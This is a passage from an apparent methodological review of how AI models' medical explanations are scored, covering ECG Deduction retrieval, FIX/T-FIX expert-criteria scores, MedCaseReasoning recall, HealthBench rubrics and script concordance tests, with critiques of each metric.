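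If an explanation cites findings that fit several diseases, the closest entries will probably be a mixture and the score will fall. Precision@k therefore also roughly measures how well the findings single out one disease, which is part of what makes an abductive inference strong. However, a careful explanation may discuss alternatives before rejecting them, which could bring in entries for those alternatives and lower the score even though the reasoning is better.

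The five entries also aren't independent of each other. The top two in the example begin with identical wording and may be versions of the same article. If an article resembles the explanation, versions of it could fill most of the list.

### Validation with three physicians

To test the pipeline, Xu and colleagues asked three physicians to write their own criteria for every label in the database. Physician A was an internal medicine resident, Physician B a cardiology fellow, and Physician C a division chief of cardiology. The researchers ran each set of criteria through the pipeline as if it were a model's explanation. They then repeated the test with parts of the pipeline removed. The table gives Precision@1.

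| Version of the pipeline | Physician A | Physician B | Physician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Raw articles, no extraction of criteria | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| No quotations | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| No standardised summaries | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| One language model instead of two | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| No LITFL | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| No Wikipedia | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
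| No WikiEM | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| No ECGPedia | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Precision@5 for the complete pipeline was 0.76, 0.78 and 0.75. Xu and colleagues had tuned the extraction step on Physician A's definitions, so the results for B and C are the fairer test. They are nearly as good as A's, which suggests the tuning didn't inflate the scores much.

Extracting the criteria clearly matters, since Precision@1 roughly halves without it. The evidence for the other parts is weaker. Removing ECGPedia changed almost nothing, and Physician B's Precision@1 rose slightly without LITFL, although Xu and colleagues write that removing any source degrades performance across the physicians' evaluations. Physician B's Precision@1 also rose without the quotations.

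The validation shows that a correct definition usually retrieves entries for the right disease. Every input was a physician's attempt to define the disease correctly, so the validation doesn't show what an incorrect definition would retrieve. Xu and colleagues report a test with reversed descriptors for Perception, but none for Deduction.

### How the models scored

Xu and colleagues applied the pipeline to the same models and tasks as the Perception checks. This table gives Precision@5.

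| Model and input | MIMIC-IV-ECG | ECG-QA diagnosis | ECG-QA rhythm | ECG-QA form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSLM | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| QoQ-Med | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, numbers | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, plot | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plot | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on every task, and its best score was 0.48, on rhythm. Claude did better with plots than with raw numbers. OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med mostly scored lower than the general-purpose models, and Xu and colleagues conclude that these two models lack medical knowledge.

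Xu and colleagues also see a substantial gap in deductive ability between the models and the physicians, whose definitions scored about 0.76, but the two groups did different tasks. The physicians knew the name of the disease and wrote down its criteria without looking at a recording, while the models had to work out the disease from a recording. A cardiologist diagnosing from a recording would sometimes get the disease wrong, and her explanations would then score lower too.

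### The recording's label or the model's conclusion

This difference matters because Deduction compares the retrieved criteria with the recording's true label, not with the model's diagnosis. Xu and colleagues don't discuss the consequences, and the analysis that follows is this report's own.

Suppose a patient has a normal sinus rhythm, but the model misreads a noisy recording and writes, "The RR intervals are irregularly irregular and there are no P waves, so this is atrial fibrillation." The inference follows the standard diagnostic criteria, although the observations are wrong. The pipeline deletes "atrial fibrillation" and retrieves, say, four entries for atrial fibrillation and one for flutter. Precision@5 is 0 because none of the entries match the true label, sinus rhythm. If the pipeline compared them with the model's own conclusion instead, the score would be 0.8.

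Suppose a model correctly diagnoses a patient's heart attack (myocardial infarction) but cites deep Q waves that aren't in the recording, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Xu and colleagues' example. If four of the five closest entries are for myocardial infarction, the score is 0.8. The score against the model's own conclusion would be the same, which is reasonable because deep Q waves do support the diagnosis. Perception is meant to detect that they are missing.

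Both models misread their recordings and then reasoned correctly from the false findings. The first scores 0 and the second 0.8 only because the second model's false finding happened to fit the patient's disease. The model in the third row of the table reports the same nonexistent Q waves but draws an absurd conclusion from them.

| Findings cited, all false | True label | Model's diagnosis | Precision@5 against true label | Precision@5 against model's diagnosis |
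|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular RR intervals, no P waves | Sinus rhythm | Atrial fibrillation | 0 | 0.8 |
| Deep Q waves | Myocardial infarction | Myocardial infarction | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Deep Q waves | Myocardial infarction | Atrial fibrillation | 0.8 | 0 |

In the third case, true-label scoring gives a high score to an inference that no textbook supports. Something like this may have happened in the rhythm task. Gemini answered correctly for 38% of the recordings, but its Precision@5 was 0.48. Even if the explanation for every correct answer had scored 1, those explanations would have contributed only 0.38 to the average. At least 0.10 must have come from explanations that resembled the criteria for the true rhythm but accompanied an answer marked wrong. Some of these answers may be harmless confusions of related rhythms, such as sinus rhythm and sinus arrhythmia.

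Scoring against the true label also makes a low score hard to interpret. Suppose a model always reasoned from its findings to its own diagnosis as well as the physicians' definitions matched their labels, with a Precision@5 of 0.76. If 33% of its diagnoses were right, as Gemini's were on MIMIC-IV-ECG, the correct ones would contribute 0.33 × 0.76 = 0.25 to its score, and the wrong ones would add a little by chance. Gemini scored 0.31, so wrong diagnoses could account for most of the gap between it and the physicians. Its low score is therefore not evidence that its inferences were bad, though this doesn't prove that they were good.

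Scoring Deduction against the true label means that one misread finding can lower both Perception and Deduction, so they aren't the independent axes Xu and colleagues present. It is still reasonable to argue for the true label, because a doctor wants reasoning that leads to the patient's actual disease, and a model scored against its own conclusion could do well by giving every patient the same diagnosis with the same textbook criteria. But that model would score poorly on both Perception and ordinary accuracy.

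The change would be easy to make, since the pipeline already has to identify the model's diagnosis to delete it. Other ECG work does not need the true label. The grading rubric in *ECG-R1* includes a score for whether the findings lead logically to the diagnosis given in the interpretation, though the grader decides what counts as logical. *RAG-TRACE* (2026), a system for writing ECG reports, retrieves criteria using the names of the diagnostic classes that its model predicts with a probability of at least 0.5. Its library has 47 entries, some with numerical thresholds, and the paper warns that meeting one threshold is not a clinical diagnosis.

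That warning applies to Deduction as well. An explanation that cites only irregular RR intervals, one of the two signs that atrial fibrillation requires, may still resemble the atrial fibrillation entries more than any others, so similarity can't show whether the model has satisfied every criterion. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* takes a more direct approach by asking the model which criteria a diagnosis requires.

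### Negation, opposites and numbers

Whichever label the pipeline uses, the score depends on the embedding model's ability to tell a finding from its opposite. Embedding models are often bad at this. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared sentences with their paraphrases and their negations. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine models scored the negation as more similar to the original than a paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. The models did better over a whole dataset, but when people had judged two sentences nearly equivalent, the models still scored the second sentence as more similar to the first than the negation was in only about 77% of cases.

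Medical text has the same problem. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports similarities of 0.80 to 0.96 between "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that text encoders are also insensitive to antonyms. ECG criteria contain many antonyms, such as wide and narrow or left and right.

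Cao didn't test Gemini's embedding model, so it may be better than these, but Xu and colleagues' examples give some cause for concern. Physician B defined incomplete right bundle branch block as a QRS duration of 0.10 to 0.11 seconds with a right-bundle shape that doesn't meet the criteria for the complete form. The two closest entries were for incomplete *left* bundle branch block, with similarities of 0.8904 and 0.8902. The first right-bundle entry came third, at 0.8898. Precision@1 was 0 and Precision@5 was 0.6.

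Numbers may also have little effect on the ranking. Physician A specified a QRS duration below 120 milliseconds, yet an entry requiring at least 120 milliseconds ranked third, narrowly ahead of two entries for the correct form. That threshold is one of the main ECG differences between the two diagnoses.

An explanation that uses negation could even score well while rejecting the right diagnosis. Suppose the patient has atrial flutter, and the model writes, "There are no saw-tooth waves, so this is not atrial flutter. It is atrial fibrillation." The pipeline deletes the model's diagnosis, atrial fibrillation, but leaves "atrial flutter" and "saw-tooth waves". If the embedding model gives little weight to "no" and "not", the closest entries will be for flutter, and the explanation will score well.

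A cross-encoder, a second model that reads the explanation and each retrieved entry together, could help. In 2023, *NevIR* found that only cross-encoders did better than random ranking on searches that depended on negation. They still weren't sufficient for good results, so adding one would require a test.

### Clues that remain after the diagnosis is removed

Xu and colleagues delete explicit mentions of the diagnosis because the explanation could otherwise retrieve the right entries by name alone. This may not be enough, because Physician B's definition, as printed, contains the abbreviation "RBBB" twice, and Physician C's contains it once. If the pipeline embedded those definitions as printed, part of the match came from the name of the disease. Xu and colleagues take Physician B's result as evidence that the metric follows clinical logic and not keywords. The result is weak evidence on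 both points, because the definition contains "RBBB" and the list has two left-bundle entries at the top.

A model's explanation can hint at the diagnosis without naming it, for example by recommending a blood thinner or mentioning "fibrillatory activity". The second example is harder to deal with because it hints at the name of atrial fibrillation but also describes something visible on the tracing, so deleting it would remove a legitimate finding.

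In the form task, some labels are themselves findings, including "inverted T-waves" and "Q waves present". If the model answers "inverted T-waves" and the pipeline deletes every mention of them, it also deletes the evidence. If the explanation also describes the T waves with the paraphrase "point downwards", the pipeline leaves that in, which reveals the answer. In both cases there is hardly any inference to test, because the model only had to report what the recording shows.

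Two simple controls would show how serious these problems are. Xu and colleagues could remove all the findings from an explanation and score only the remaining text. A high score would mean that leftover clues accounted for much of the original score. They could also use the list of opposites from their Perception test to reverse the physicians' definitions, changing "wide" to "narrow" and "left" to "right". If Precision@1 stayed near 0.8, the metric would be detecting the topic of an explanation rather than whether its reasoning was correct.

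## Scoring explanations against criteria written by experts

Deduction compares a whole explanation with articles about diseases. Another approach is to ask experts in advance which input features matter for a task, then score each part of an explanation against their list. This also works outside medicine, and for predictions as well as diagnoses.

### Scoring groups of input features

*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to the features that heatmaps highlight. It scores groups of pixels, words or time points, because a single pixel means little to an expert.

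One of their medical tasks uses 1,015 images from gallbladder operations. Surgeons had outlined the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle, a small area that a surgeon clears before cutting anything. The *expert alignment* of a group of pixels is its overlap with the best-matching outline, measured by intersection over union. Then:

- pixel score = average alignment of the groups that contain the pixel, or 0 if there are none
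- FIXScore = average pixel score over the whole image

Suppose a group covers 90 of the gallbladder's 120 pixels and 30 pixels outside it. The overlap is 90 pixels and the union is 150, so the group's alignment is 0.6. A pixel that belongs only to this group scores 0.6. If it also belongs to a group with an alignment of 0.2, it scores 0.4.

Common methods of grouping pixels scored badly on the gallbladder images. Segment Anything, a large model that outlines objects, scored 0.36. Quickshift, which merges similar neighbouring pixels, scored 0.27, and a grid of equal squares scored 0.03. But the highest score, 0.46, came from putting the whole image into one group. The intersection over union of the whole image and an outline is the share of the image inside the outline, so 0.46 reflects how much of the picture the largest region fills. Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align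 poorly with expert knowledge. That is probably right, but this metric is a poor guide to the size of the problem, because the highest score goes to leaving the image undivided.

On chest X-rays, Quickshift scored highest at 0.34, compared with 0.22 for the whole image. The anatomical outlines came from a segmentation model because the researchers couldn't find a dataset with both disease labels and outlined anatomy. FIXScore doesn't test faithfulness. Quickshift groups pixels without using a classifier, so a high score doesn't show that any classifier relied on those groups.

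### From pixels to claims

Havaldar and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, extended the idea to written explanations with T-FIX. In the current version, GPT-5-mini carries out every step:

1. It splits the explanation into atomic claims, each expressing one idea that makes sense by itself.
2. It removes claims that the input doesn't support and claims that don't help to explain the prediction.
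3. For each expert criterion, it gathers the remaining claims that relate to it. A claim can belong to several groups.
4. It labels each group's match with its criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).

Let s(k) be the score of the group for criterion k. Then, for an explanation with n claims:

- claim score c(i) = the highest s(k) among the groups that contain claim i, or 0 if there are none
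- T-FIX score = (c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n)) / n

The claims removed in the second step still count towards n, so they lower the average.

The first version of T-FIX scored each claim separately, and the experts objected. One sepsis criterion requires at least two signs of systemic inflammation (the SIRS criteria), such as a temperature above 38°C and a heart rate above 90. An explanation might state the temperature in one claim and the heart rate in another. Separate scoring gives each claim 0.5 as a partial match, but the two claims together meet the criterion, so each gets 1 when they are scored as a group.

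Havaldar and colleagues also justify taking the highest score rather than the average, which FIX uses. They prove that the maximum is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: one complete match is enough for full marks, adding a weaker match never lowers the score, a claim with one score keeps that score, and no claim scores more than its best match. With an average, a claim that fully matched the age criterion would score only 0.5 if GPT-5-mini also put it in a group that scored 0.

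Combining group scores with the maximum can give a weak claim the same score as stronger claims in its group. Suppose an explanation adds "Her vital signs are a concern" to the temperature and heart rate claims. If GPT-5-mini puts all three in the SIRS group and labels the group complete, the vague claim also gets a score of 1. This may happen fairly often, because the researchers encouraged GPT-5-mini to include more claims in groups after finding that it left relevant ones out.

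The researchers chose a coarse three-point scale after first trying scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. On the finer scale, the difference between 0.4 and 0.6 was unclear, and the scores changed from run to run.

### How the criteria were made

OpenAI's o3 model drafted criteria with citations for each task from a literature search. Experts then removed, added and reworded criteria over at least two rounds. The final sepsis list has nine criteria, including an age of at least 65, a serum lactate of at least 2 mmol/L, and low blood pressure.

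Starting from the literature makes sense because a list that one doctor writes from memory may reflect that doctor's habits. But reviewers of a finished list may notice a wrong item more easily than a missing one, and they may accept items they would never have written themselves. One way to test for this is to have other experts write their own lists without seeing the draft, then compare their lists with it.

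Having a model draft the criteria could also make the benchmark easier for models. Language models learn from much of the same literature, so they may cite the textbook signs that o3 found and miss things that clinicians notice in practice but seldom write down. This would raise every model's score, so comparing models wouldn't reveal it. The paper's instructions for adding a new field make the problem worse by treating expert review of the drafted criteria as optional, since without that review the score would measure agreement with o3.

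The lists also don't weight their criteria. One T-FIX task is to predict cardiac arrest from two minutes of ECG and the patient's age, sex, race and reason for admission. Four of its ten criteria concern the patient's background: advanced age, male sex, existing heart disease, and critical illness such as sepsis. An explanation that says only "He is 74, he is male, and he has severe heart failure" could therefore score 1.0 without mentioning the ECG. All three facts raise the risk, but a cardiologist would presumably also want to know whether the QRS complex was widening, an "ominous finding" according to the list.

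One sepsis criterion gives credit for citing early antibiotics or blood cultures as signs that doctors suspect a serious infection. But the labels for this task also use antibiotics or a blood culture as evidence of infection, so an explanation that cites a culture is partly repeating the doctors' suspicion that the labels already reflect.

### Two explanations that score 0.5

Suppose a 78-year-old woman comes to an emergency department. Her record shows a heart rate of 104, a blood pressure of 124/76, a lactate of 3.1 mmol/L and signs of kidney trouble. She takes a statin, and doctors have drawn blood cultures. Two models both predict a high risk of sepsis and give these invented explanations:

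| First explanation | Score | Second explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is 78. | 1 | She is elderly. | 0.5 |
| Her lactate is 3.1 mmol/L. | 1 | Her lactate is abnormal. | 0.5 |
| Her heart rate is 104. | 0.5 | Her heart is beating fast. | 0.5 |
| Her blood pressure has fallen to 82/50. | 0 | Some of her organ function tests are off. | 0.5 |
| She takes a statin. | 0 | Her doctors seem worried about infection. | 0.5 |
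| **Average** | **0.5** | **Average** | **0.5** |

In the first explanation, the age and lactate claims fully match their criteria. The heart rate claim is a partial match because it covers only one of the two required SIRS signs. The blood pressure claim is false, and the statin claim is true but irrelevant. The total is 2.5 out of 5.

Every claim in the second explanation is true and relates to an item on the experts' list, but none is specific enough for a complete match. The total is again 2.5 out of 5.

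A doctor would want to know why an explanation scored 0.5. The first explanation includes a dangerously low blood pressure that the patient doesn't have, and a doctor who acted on it could treat the patient for shock. The second is vague but wouldn't mislead anyone about the patient's condition. The models need different improvements because the first invents measurements and the second doesn't state the ones it has.

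The score also treats false and irrelevant claims alike. If the first model replaced the invented blood pressure with a true remark about the patient's hair colour, it would still score 0.5. In the filtering step, GPT-5-mini gives one yes-or-no verdict on whether a claim is both supported and useful, so the verdicts can't be used to count the two faults separately. To do that, a researcher would have to change the prompt or read GPT-5-mini's written reasons.

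Like Perception, this score does not penalize omissions. An explanation that said only "She is 78" would score 1. Repetition can raise the score. If the first explanation added "She is well over 65", its score would rise from 0.5 to 3.5/6, or 0.58. This could matter in practice, because the experts who reviewed the cardiac task found two nearly identical claims about the regularity of the rhythm.

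### Checking the pipeline

Havaldar and colleagues validated the pipeline by annotating its output for 35 explanations, five from each task. The explanations contained 295 claims, about eight each. Annotators marked each step's output as accurate (1), partly accurate (0.5) or wrong (0). Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

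| Step | Number checked | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 35 explanations | 0.943 | 0.717 |
| Filtering and grouping | 295 claims | 0.871 | 0.402 |
| Scoring against criteria | 211 claims | 0.923 | 0.405 |

The accuracies are high, but the kappas for the last two steps are modest. Suppose two annotators each accept 92% of the scores. They would agree about 85% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.405 means they agree about 91% of the time. But they would both reject only about 29% of the scores that at least one of them rejects. The annotators may therefore often disagree about which scores are wrong, even though they agree that most are fine.

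The annotators were machine learning PhD students who co-wrote the paper and had learned from the experts how to judge alignment. They judged scores the pipeline had already assigned, which probably produces more agreement than scoring the claims from scratch.

It is also unclear which pipeline these numbers come from. An earlier version of the paper, whose pipeline used GPT-4o and had no grouping step, reports exactly the same counts, accuracies and kappas. The annotation study therefore probably predates the grouping step, in which case the current pipeline has no separate numerical validation.

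Experts interviewed in each field agreed with most of the scores but found some recurring problems. For example, the pipeline called the claim that fading light at all wavelengths supports a particular type of supernova a complete match, but the experts said that many short-lived events fade this way. On the gallbladder images, the experts found descriptions of tissue that wasn't there. On the cardiac task, they noticed a 30-year-old described as of "advanced age", and they said that the scores were often right even when the reasons given for them were incomplete or slightly inaccurate.

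The sepsis experts had a more basic objection, which was that explanations tended to mix risk factors with diagnostic criteria. Old age, for example, makes sepsis more likely but isn't a criterion for diagnosing it. They also said that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than a scoring system. A doctor might reasonably worry about a patient who meets none of the nine thresholds but is getting worse on several measures at once, and an explanation based on that decline could score badly.

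### Six models on seven tasks

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models in January 2026, using 100 examples per task. The table gives the scores with the simplest prompt, which asked for an answer and three to five sentences of explanation. "Mass maps" are images of how matter is distributed in a simulated universe. The model uses them to estimate two cosmological quantities.

| Model | Mass maps | Supernovae | Politeness | Emotion | Gallbladder surgery | Cardiac arrest | Sepsis |
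|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

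No model was best overall. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score on cardiac arrest but one of the lowest on sepsis, and the two Gemini models had the opposite pattern.

Scores were lower in medicine, which Havaldar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of clinical reasoning. Their text gives a range of 0.22 to 0.68 for the medical tasks, but their results include gallbladder scores of up to 0.77. The low scores are mainly on cardiac arrest and sepsis.

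Differences between the two lists of criteria may explain part of the gap between the emotion and sepsis scores. One emotion criterion is whether the overall tone is pleasant or unpleasant, which almost any sensible comment on a message will address. Most of the sepsis criteria require a number above a threshold or a combination of signs. A model that reasoned equally well about both tasks could therefore score much lower on sepsis, so we can't use these scores to measure how much worse the models' medical reasoning is.

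More elaborate prompts didn't reliably raise the score. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it in 19 of the 42 model-task pairs and lowered it in 23. A "Socratic" prompt, which told the model to question itself and describe the exchange, lowered it in 36. Self-questioning may have lowered the scores without making the reasoning worse. The explanation still had to fit into three to five sentences, and any sentence that raised a question or doubt was likely to produce claims that matched no criterion.

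Havaldar and colleagues also looked at how widely the models drew on the lists. Tasks with higher scores, such as politeness and emotion, tended to have explanations that used the criteria more evenly, while cardiac and gallbladder explanations repeatedly used the same few. The researchers suggest that covering more criteria may improve alignment but say they can't establish the cause. Their measure of coverage, Shannon entropy, can also reach higher values when a list has more criteria, and the politeness and emotion lists have 19 and 18, compared with 10 for cardiac arrest and 9 for gallbladder surgery.

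### Changing the judge

GPT-5-mini produced some of the explanations and also graded all of them. To test how much this mattered, Havaldar and colleagues repeated the grading on three tasks with two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They conclude that the rankings are largely consistent.

That holds at the bottom of the mass maps ranking, where all three judges put the two Claude models last, but not for gallbladder surgery. On that task, GPT-5.2 Pro came last of the six models with GPT-5-mini as the judge (0.54), second with Gemini (0.68) and first with Qwen (0.69). The paper says Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were always the bottom two for gallbladder surgery, but its published scores for the GPT-5-mini judge contradict this.

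The scores also varied a lot between judges. Claude Haiku's explanations for mass maps received 0.74 from GPT-5-mini and 0.45 from Gemini. A T-FIX score is therefore only meaningful if the judge is named, and scores from different judges shouldn't be compared.

The judges show some sign of favoring related models, but not consistently. On mass maps, the GPT judge ranked GPT-5.2 Pro first and the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. On gallbladder surgery, however, the GPT judge ranked GPT-5.2 Pro last and the Gemini judge ranked GPT-5-mini first.

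The hardest part of the judge's task is probably checking whether a claim is true of the input. In the sepsis task, the judge can look up a lactate value in the record. In the cardiac task, the ECG is a graph of two minutes of signal, or 60,000 measurements at 500 samples per second. To check a claim that the QRS complex is widening, the judge has to detect a change of a few hundredths of a second on that graph. Code that measures the signal, as in Perception, would be much better suited to this check.

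A different judge can't fix a poor list of criteria. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that only a few experts reviewed each list, so it is hard to know how many of the criteria other specialists would accept, and experts can disagree substantially. But the method uses experts' time efficiently, because once they have settled a list, anyone can score new explanations without consulting them again. The researchers spent only about $1,500 on model access for the whole project.

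### Alignment and accuracy

Havaldar and colleagues tested whether models that reason like experts are right more often. They correlated alignment with accuracy for each task and prompt, and most of the correlations were weak or not statistically significant.

On the supernova task, GPT-5-mini had an alignment score of 0.89 with the plain prompt. Its explanations discussed the features that astrophysicists care about, such as how quickly the light rises and fades, but it chose the right one of 14 object types only 19% of the time.

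T-FIX scores an explanation's claims and not its conclusion, so unlike Deduction, which scores against the true label, it can give full marks to an explanation of a wrong answer.

Havaldar and colleagues overstate their findings when they call expert alignment "orthogonal" to accuracy. With 100 examples, their test had an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.20, and a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.10. A moderate correlation is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

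Accuracy may also be too noisy to show whether expert-like reasoning helps, because the reference answers are a rough substitute and the models do little better than guessing. The cardiac arrest task counts a patient as positive if at least three vital signs, such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, were outside set limits within a two-minute window, whether or not the patient had a cardiac arrest. Many patients with such readings never have one. With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 38.5% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

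## Measuring agreement with experts who disagree

The T-FIX criteria treat expert opinion as one agreed list, but experts often disagree, even about the diagnosis. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists interpreting breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% on borderline cases. It also cites trials of the standard psychiatric criteria, where the kappa for agreement on major depression was 0.28.

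Experts also disagree about the reasoning behind a diagnosis. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second human panel rescored 30 cases that an expert panel had already scored. The rank correlation between the two panels was 0.40 for the diagnosis, 0.31 for the reasoning and 0.11 for the list of alternative diagnoses. These correlations are low, though 30 cases are too few to estimate them precisely.

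Physicians can also reach the same diagnosis for different reasons. One cardiologist might diagnose atrial fibrillation because the RR intervals are irregular and the P waves are missing. Another might reason by exclusion. The absence of saw-tooth waves counts against flutter, and the absence of P waves of several different shapes counts against multifocal atrial tachycardia, another irregular rhythm. A model scored against only one of these explanations would lose marks for giving the other.

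Researchers turn expert judgment into a score in three main ways. They count how many of a clinician's written reasons a model also gives, check a response against criteria that physicians endorse, or give credit according to how many panel members chose the same answer.

### Counting a clinician's reasons

*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu et al., 2025) takes its reference explanations from published case reports, in which doctors describe one patient, typically with a rare or complex disease. OpenAI's o4-mini converted each report into a description of the patient, a numbered list of the doctors' reasons, and a final diagnosis. The dataset has 14,489 cases, including 897 in the test set. Physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases found the reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant 93% of the time.

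The score, *reasoning recall*, is calculated for each case and then averaged:

reasoning recall = reference reasons that the model also gives / all reference reasons

Many of the reference reasons rule out an alternative diagnosis. In one case, a patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism. The reference diagnosis is schizophrenia, and its three reasons rule out a recurrence of Wilson disease, a side effect of a transplant drug, and drug use or another medical cause. Llama 3.1 8B gave one of the three reasons and attributed the psychosis to the transplant.

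Recall is therefore mostly a test of completeness, particularly of whether the model considered the same alternatives as the doctors. It is a poor test of domain validity because it does not penalise false or irrelevant reasons. Wu and colleagues chose not to penalise any extra reasons because a case report may not list every good one, which is a fair concern.

Suppose the reference is the explanation by exclusion from the atrial fibrillation example. A model that cites irregular RR intervals and missing P waves would score 0 out of 2, even though its reasons meet the standard criteria. A model that gives both exclusions and adds an invented QRS duration of 160 milliseconds would score 2 out of 2.

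The judge can't detect the invented duration because its prompt contains only the two lists of reasons, not the patient's case. The prompt's instructions count "The patient has a fever due to a viral infection" as a match for "The patient has a fever", whether or not the infection is viral. A physician who checked 89 of the judge's decisions agreed with 84 of them, so the matching seems reliable, but a match shows only that the model's reason resembles one in the reference.

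The reference can also depend on information that the model never received. In one of the paper's examples, the diagnosis is sebaceous carcinoma, a rare breast cancer. The reference reasons are based on oil-gland features in the tumour cells and a stain that detects glycogen, but the case description mentions neither.

Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, used reasoning recall to evaluate a model trained on clinical guidelines. They converted guideline recommendations into 2,793 short programs, then trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions and answers generated from the programs. The resulting model, MedGuideX-9B, had a reasoning recall of 62.77%, compared with 50.78% for GPT-5.0.

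Although MedGuideX recovered more of the doctors' reasons than GPT-5.0, it diagnosed fewer of the test cases correctly (41.36% compared with 54.96%).

Length may explain part of the difference in recall. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the length of a model's reasoning and its recall, and GPT-5.0's explanations are much shorter than MedGuideX's in the examples that Shen and colleagues print. GPT-5.0 may also have considered alternatives in hidden reasoning that it left out of its answer. Wu and colleagues didn't calculate recall for OpenAI's o3 because they couldn't see its full reasoning. The 12-point gap is good evidence that MedGuideX writes down more of the doctors' reasons, but weak evidence that it reasons better.

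### Criteria that physicians endorse

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations, uses rubrics instead of reference explanations. A rubric lists criteria for a good response, and GPT-4.1 marks each one as met or not met. Physicians wrote the criteria, and 34 of them are *consensus criteria*, which physicians jointly validated as important. These cover behaviour such as asking for missing information, referring emergencies and expressing uncertainty.

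Experts can agree that a criterion matters but disagree on whether a response meets it. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether one response met one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each response-criterion pair, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

That is worse than it sounds, because the physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two people who marked "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on only about 35% of the pairs. If every pair had exactly two judges, kappa would be about 0.36.

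Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, so the disagreement did not come from a few unusually harsh physicians. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was noise.

Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as in conversations without uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity made no measurable difference. Adding the missing details to the test cases might reduce disagreement, but only a little, since this kind of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

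A rubric mainly tests completeness. It tests domain validity only where a criterion requires a particular inference, such as "says that missing P waves support atrial fibrillation", rather than just a recommendation, such as "advises the patient to seek emergency care". The grader sees the conversation as well as the response, so it can check a claim against what the patient said. But if the patient only described an ECG, the grader can't check the recording.

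Rubrics can also give low scores to good doctors. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. The researchers asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians grade the answers. The physicians' answers met an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 language models tested met between 39.6% and 52.1%.

This doesn't show that the models were better doctors, because GPT-5.1 graded the models while humans graded the physicians. Most of the physicians in the answering and grading pool were residents. Doctors probably also leave out things that a patient or colleague doesn't need to hear, while a model can list everything that might earn a mark.

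Zheng and colleagues' main score gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 criteria, a threshold they took from the physicians' average. But the physicians' median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero.

### Partial credit from a panel

A *script concordance test* keeps the experts' disagreement in the score. The person or model taking the test reads a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, then says how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, typically on a five-point scale. A panel of experts answers the same question, and:

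credit = experts who chose the same answer / experts who chose the most popular answer

Suppose a patient has palpitations, a doctor suspects atrial fibrillation, and a short ECG strip shows irregular RR intervals. Ten cardiologists say how the strip affects the diagnosis:

| Answer | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat more likely | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Much more likely | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| No change | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
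| Somewhat or much less likely | 0 | 0 |

The test measures how closely a model's answer matches experts' answers on a single inference. This is closely related to domain validity, because accepted reasoning is largely what experts in the field agree on. The test doesn't measure completeness or score a written explanation, so a model could choose "somewhat more likely" for a terrible reason and get full credit. The score is simple arithmetic, so no grader has to look at the case, but the panel saw the same case when it answered.

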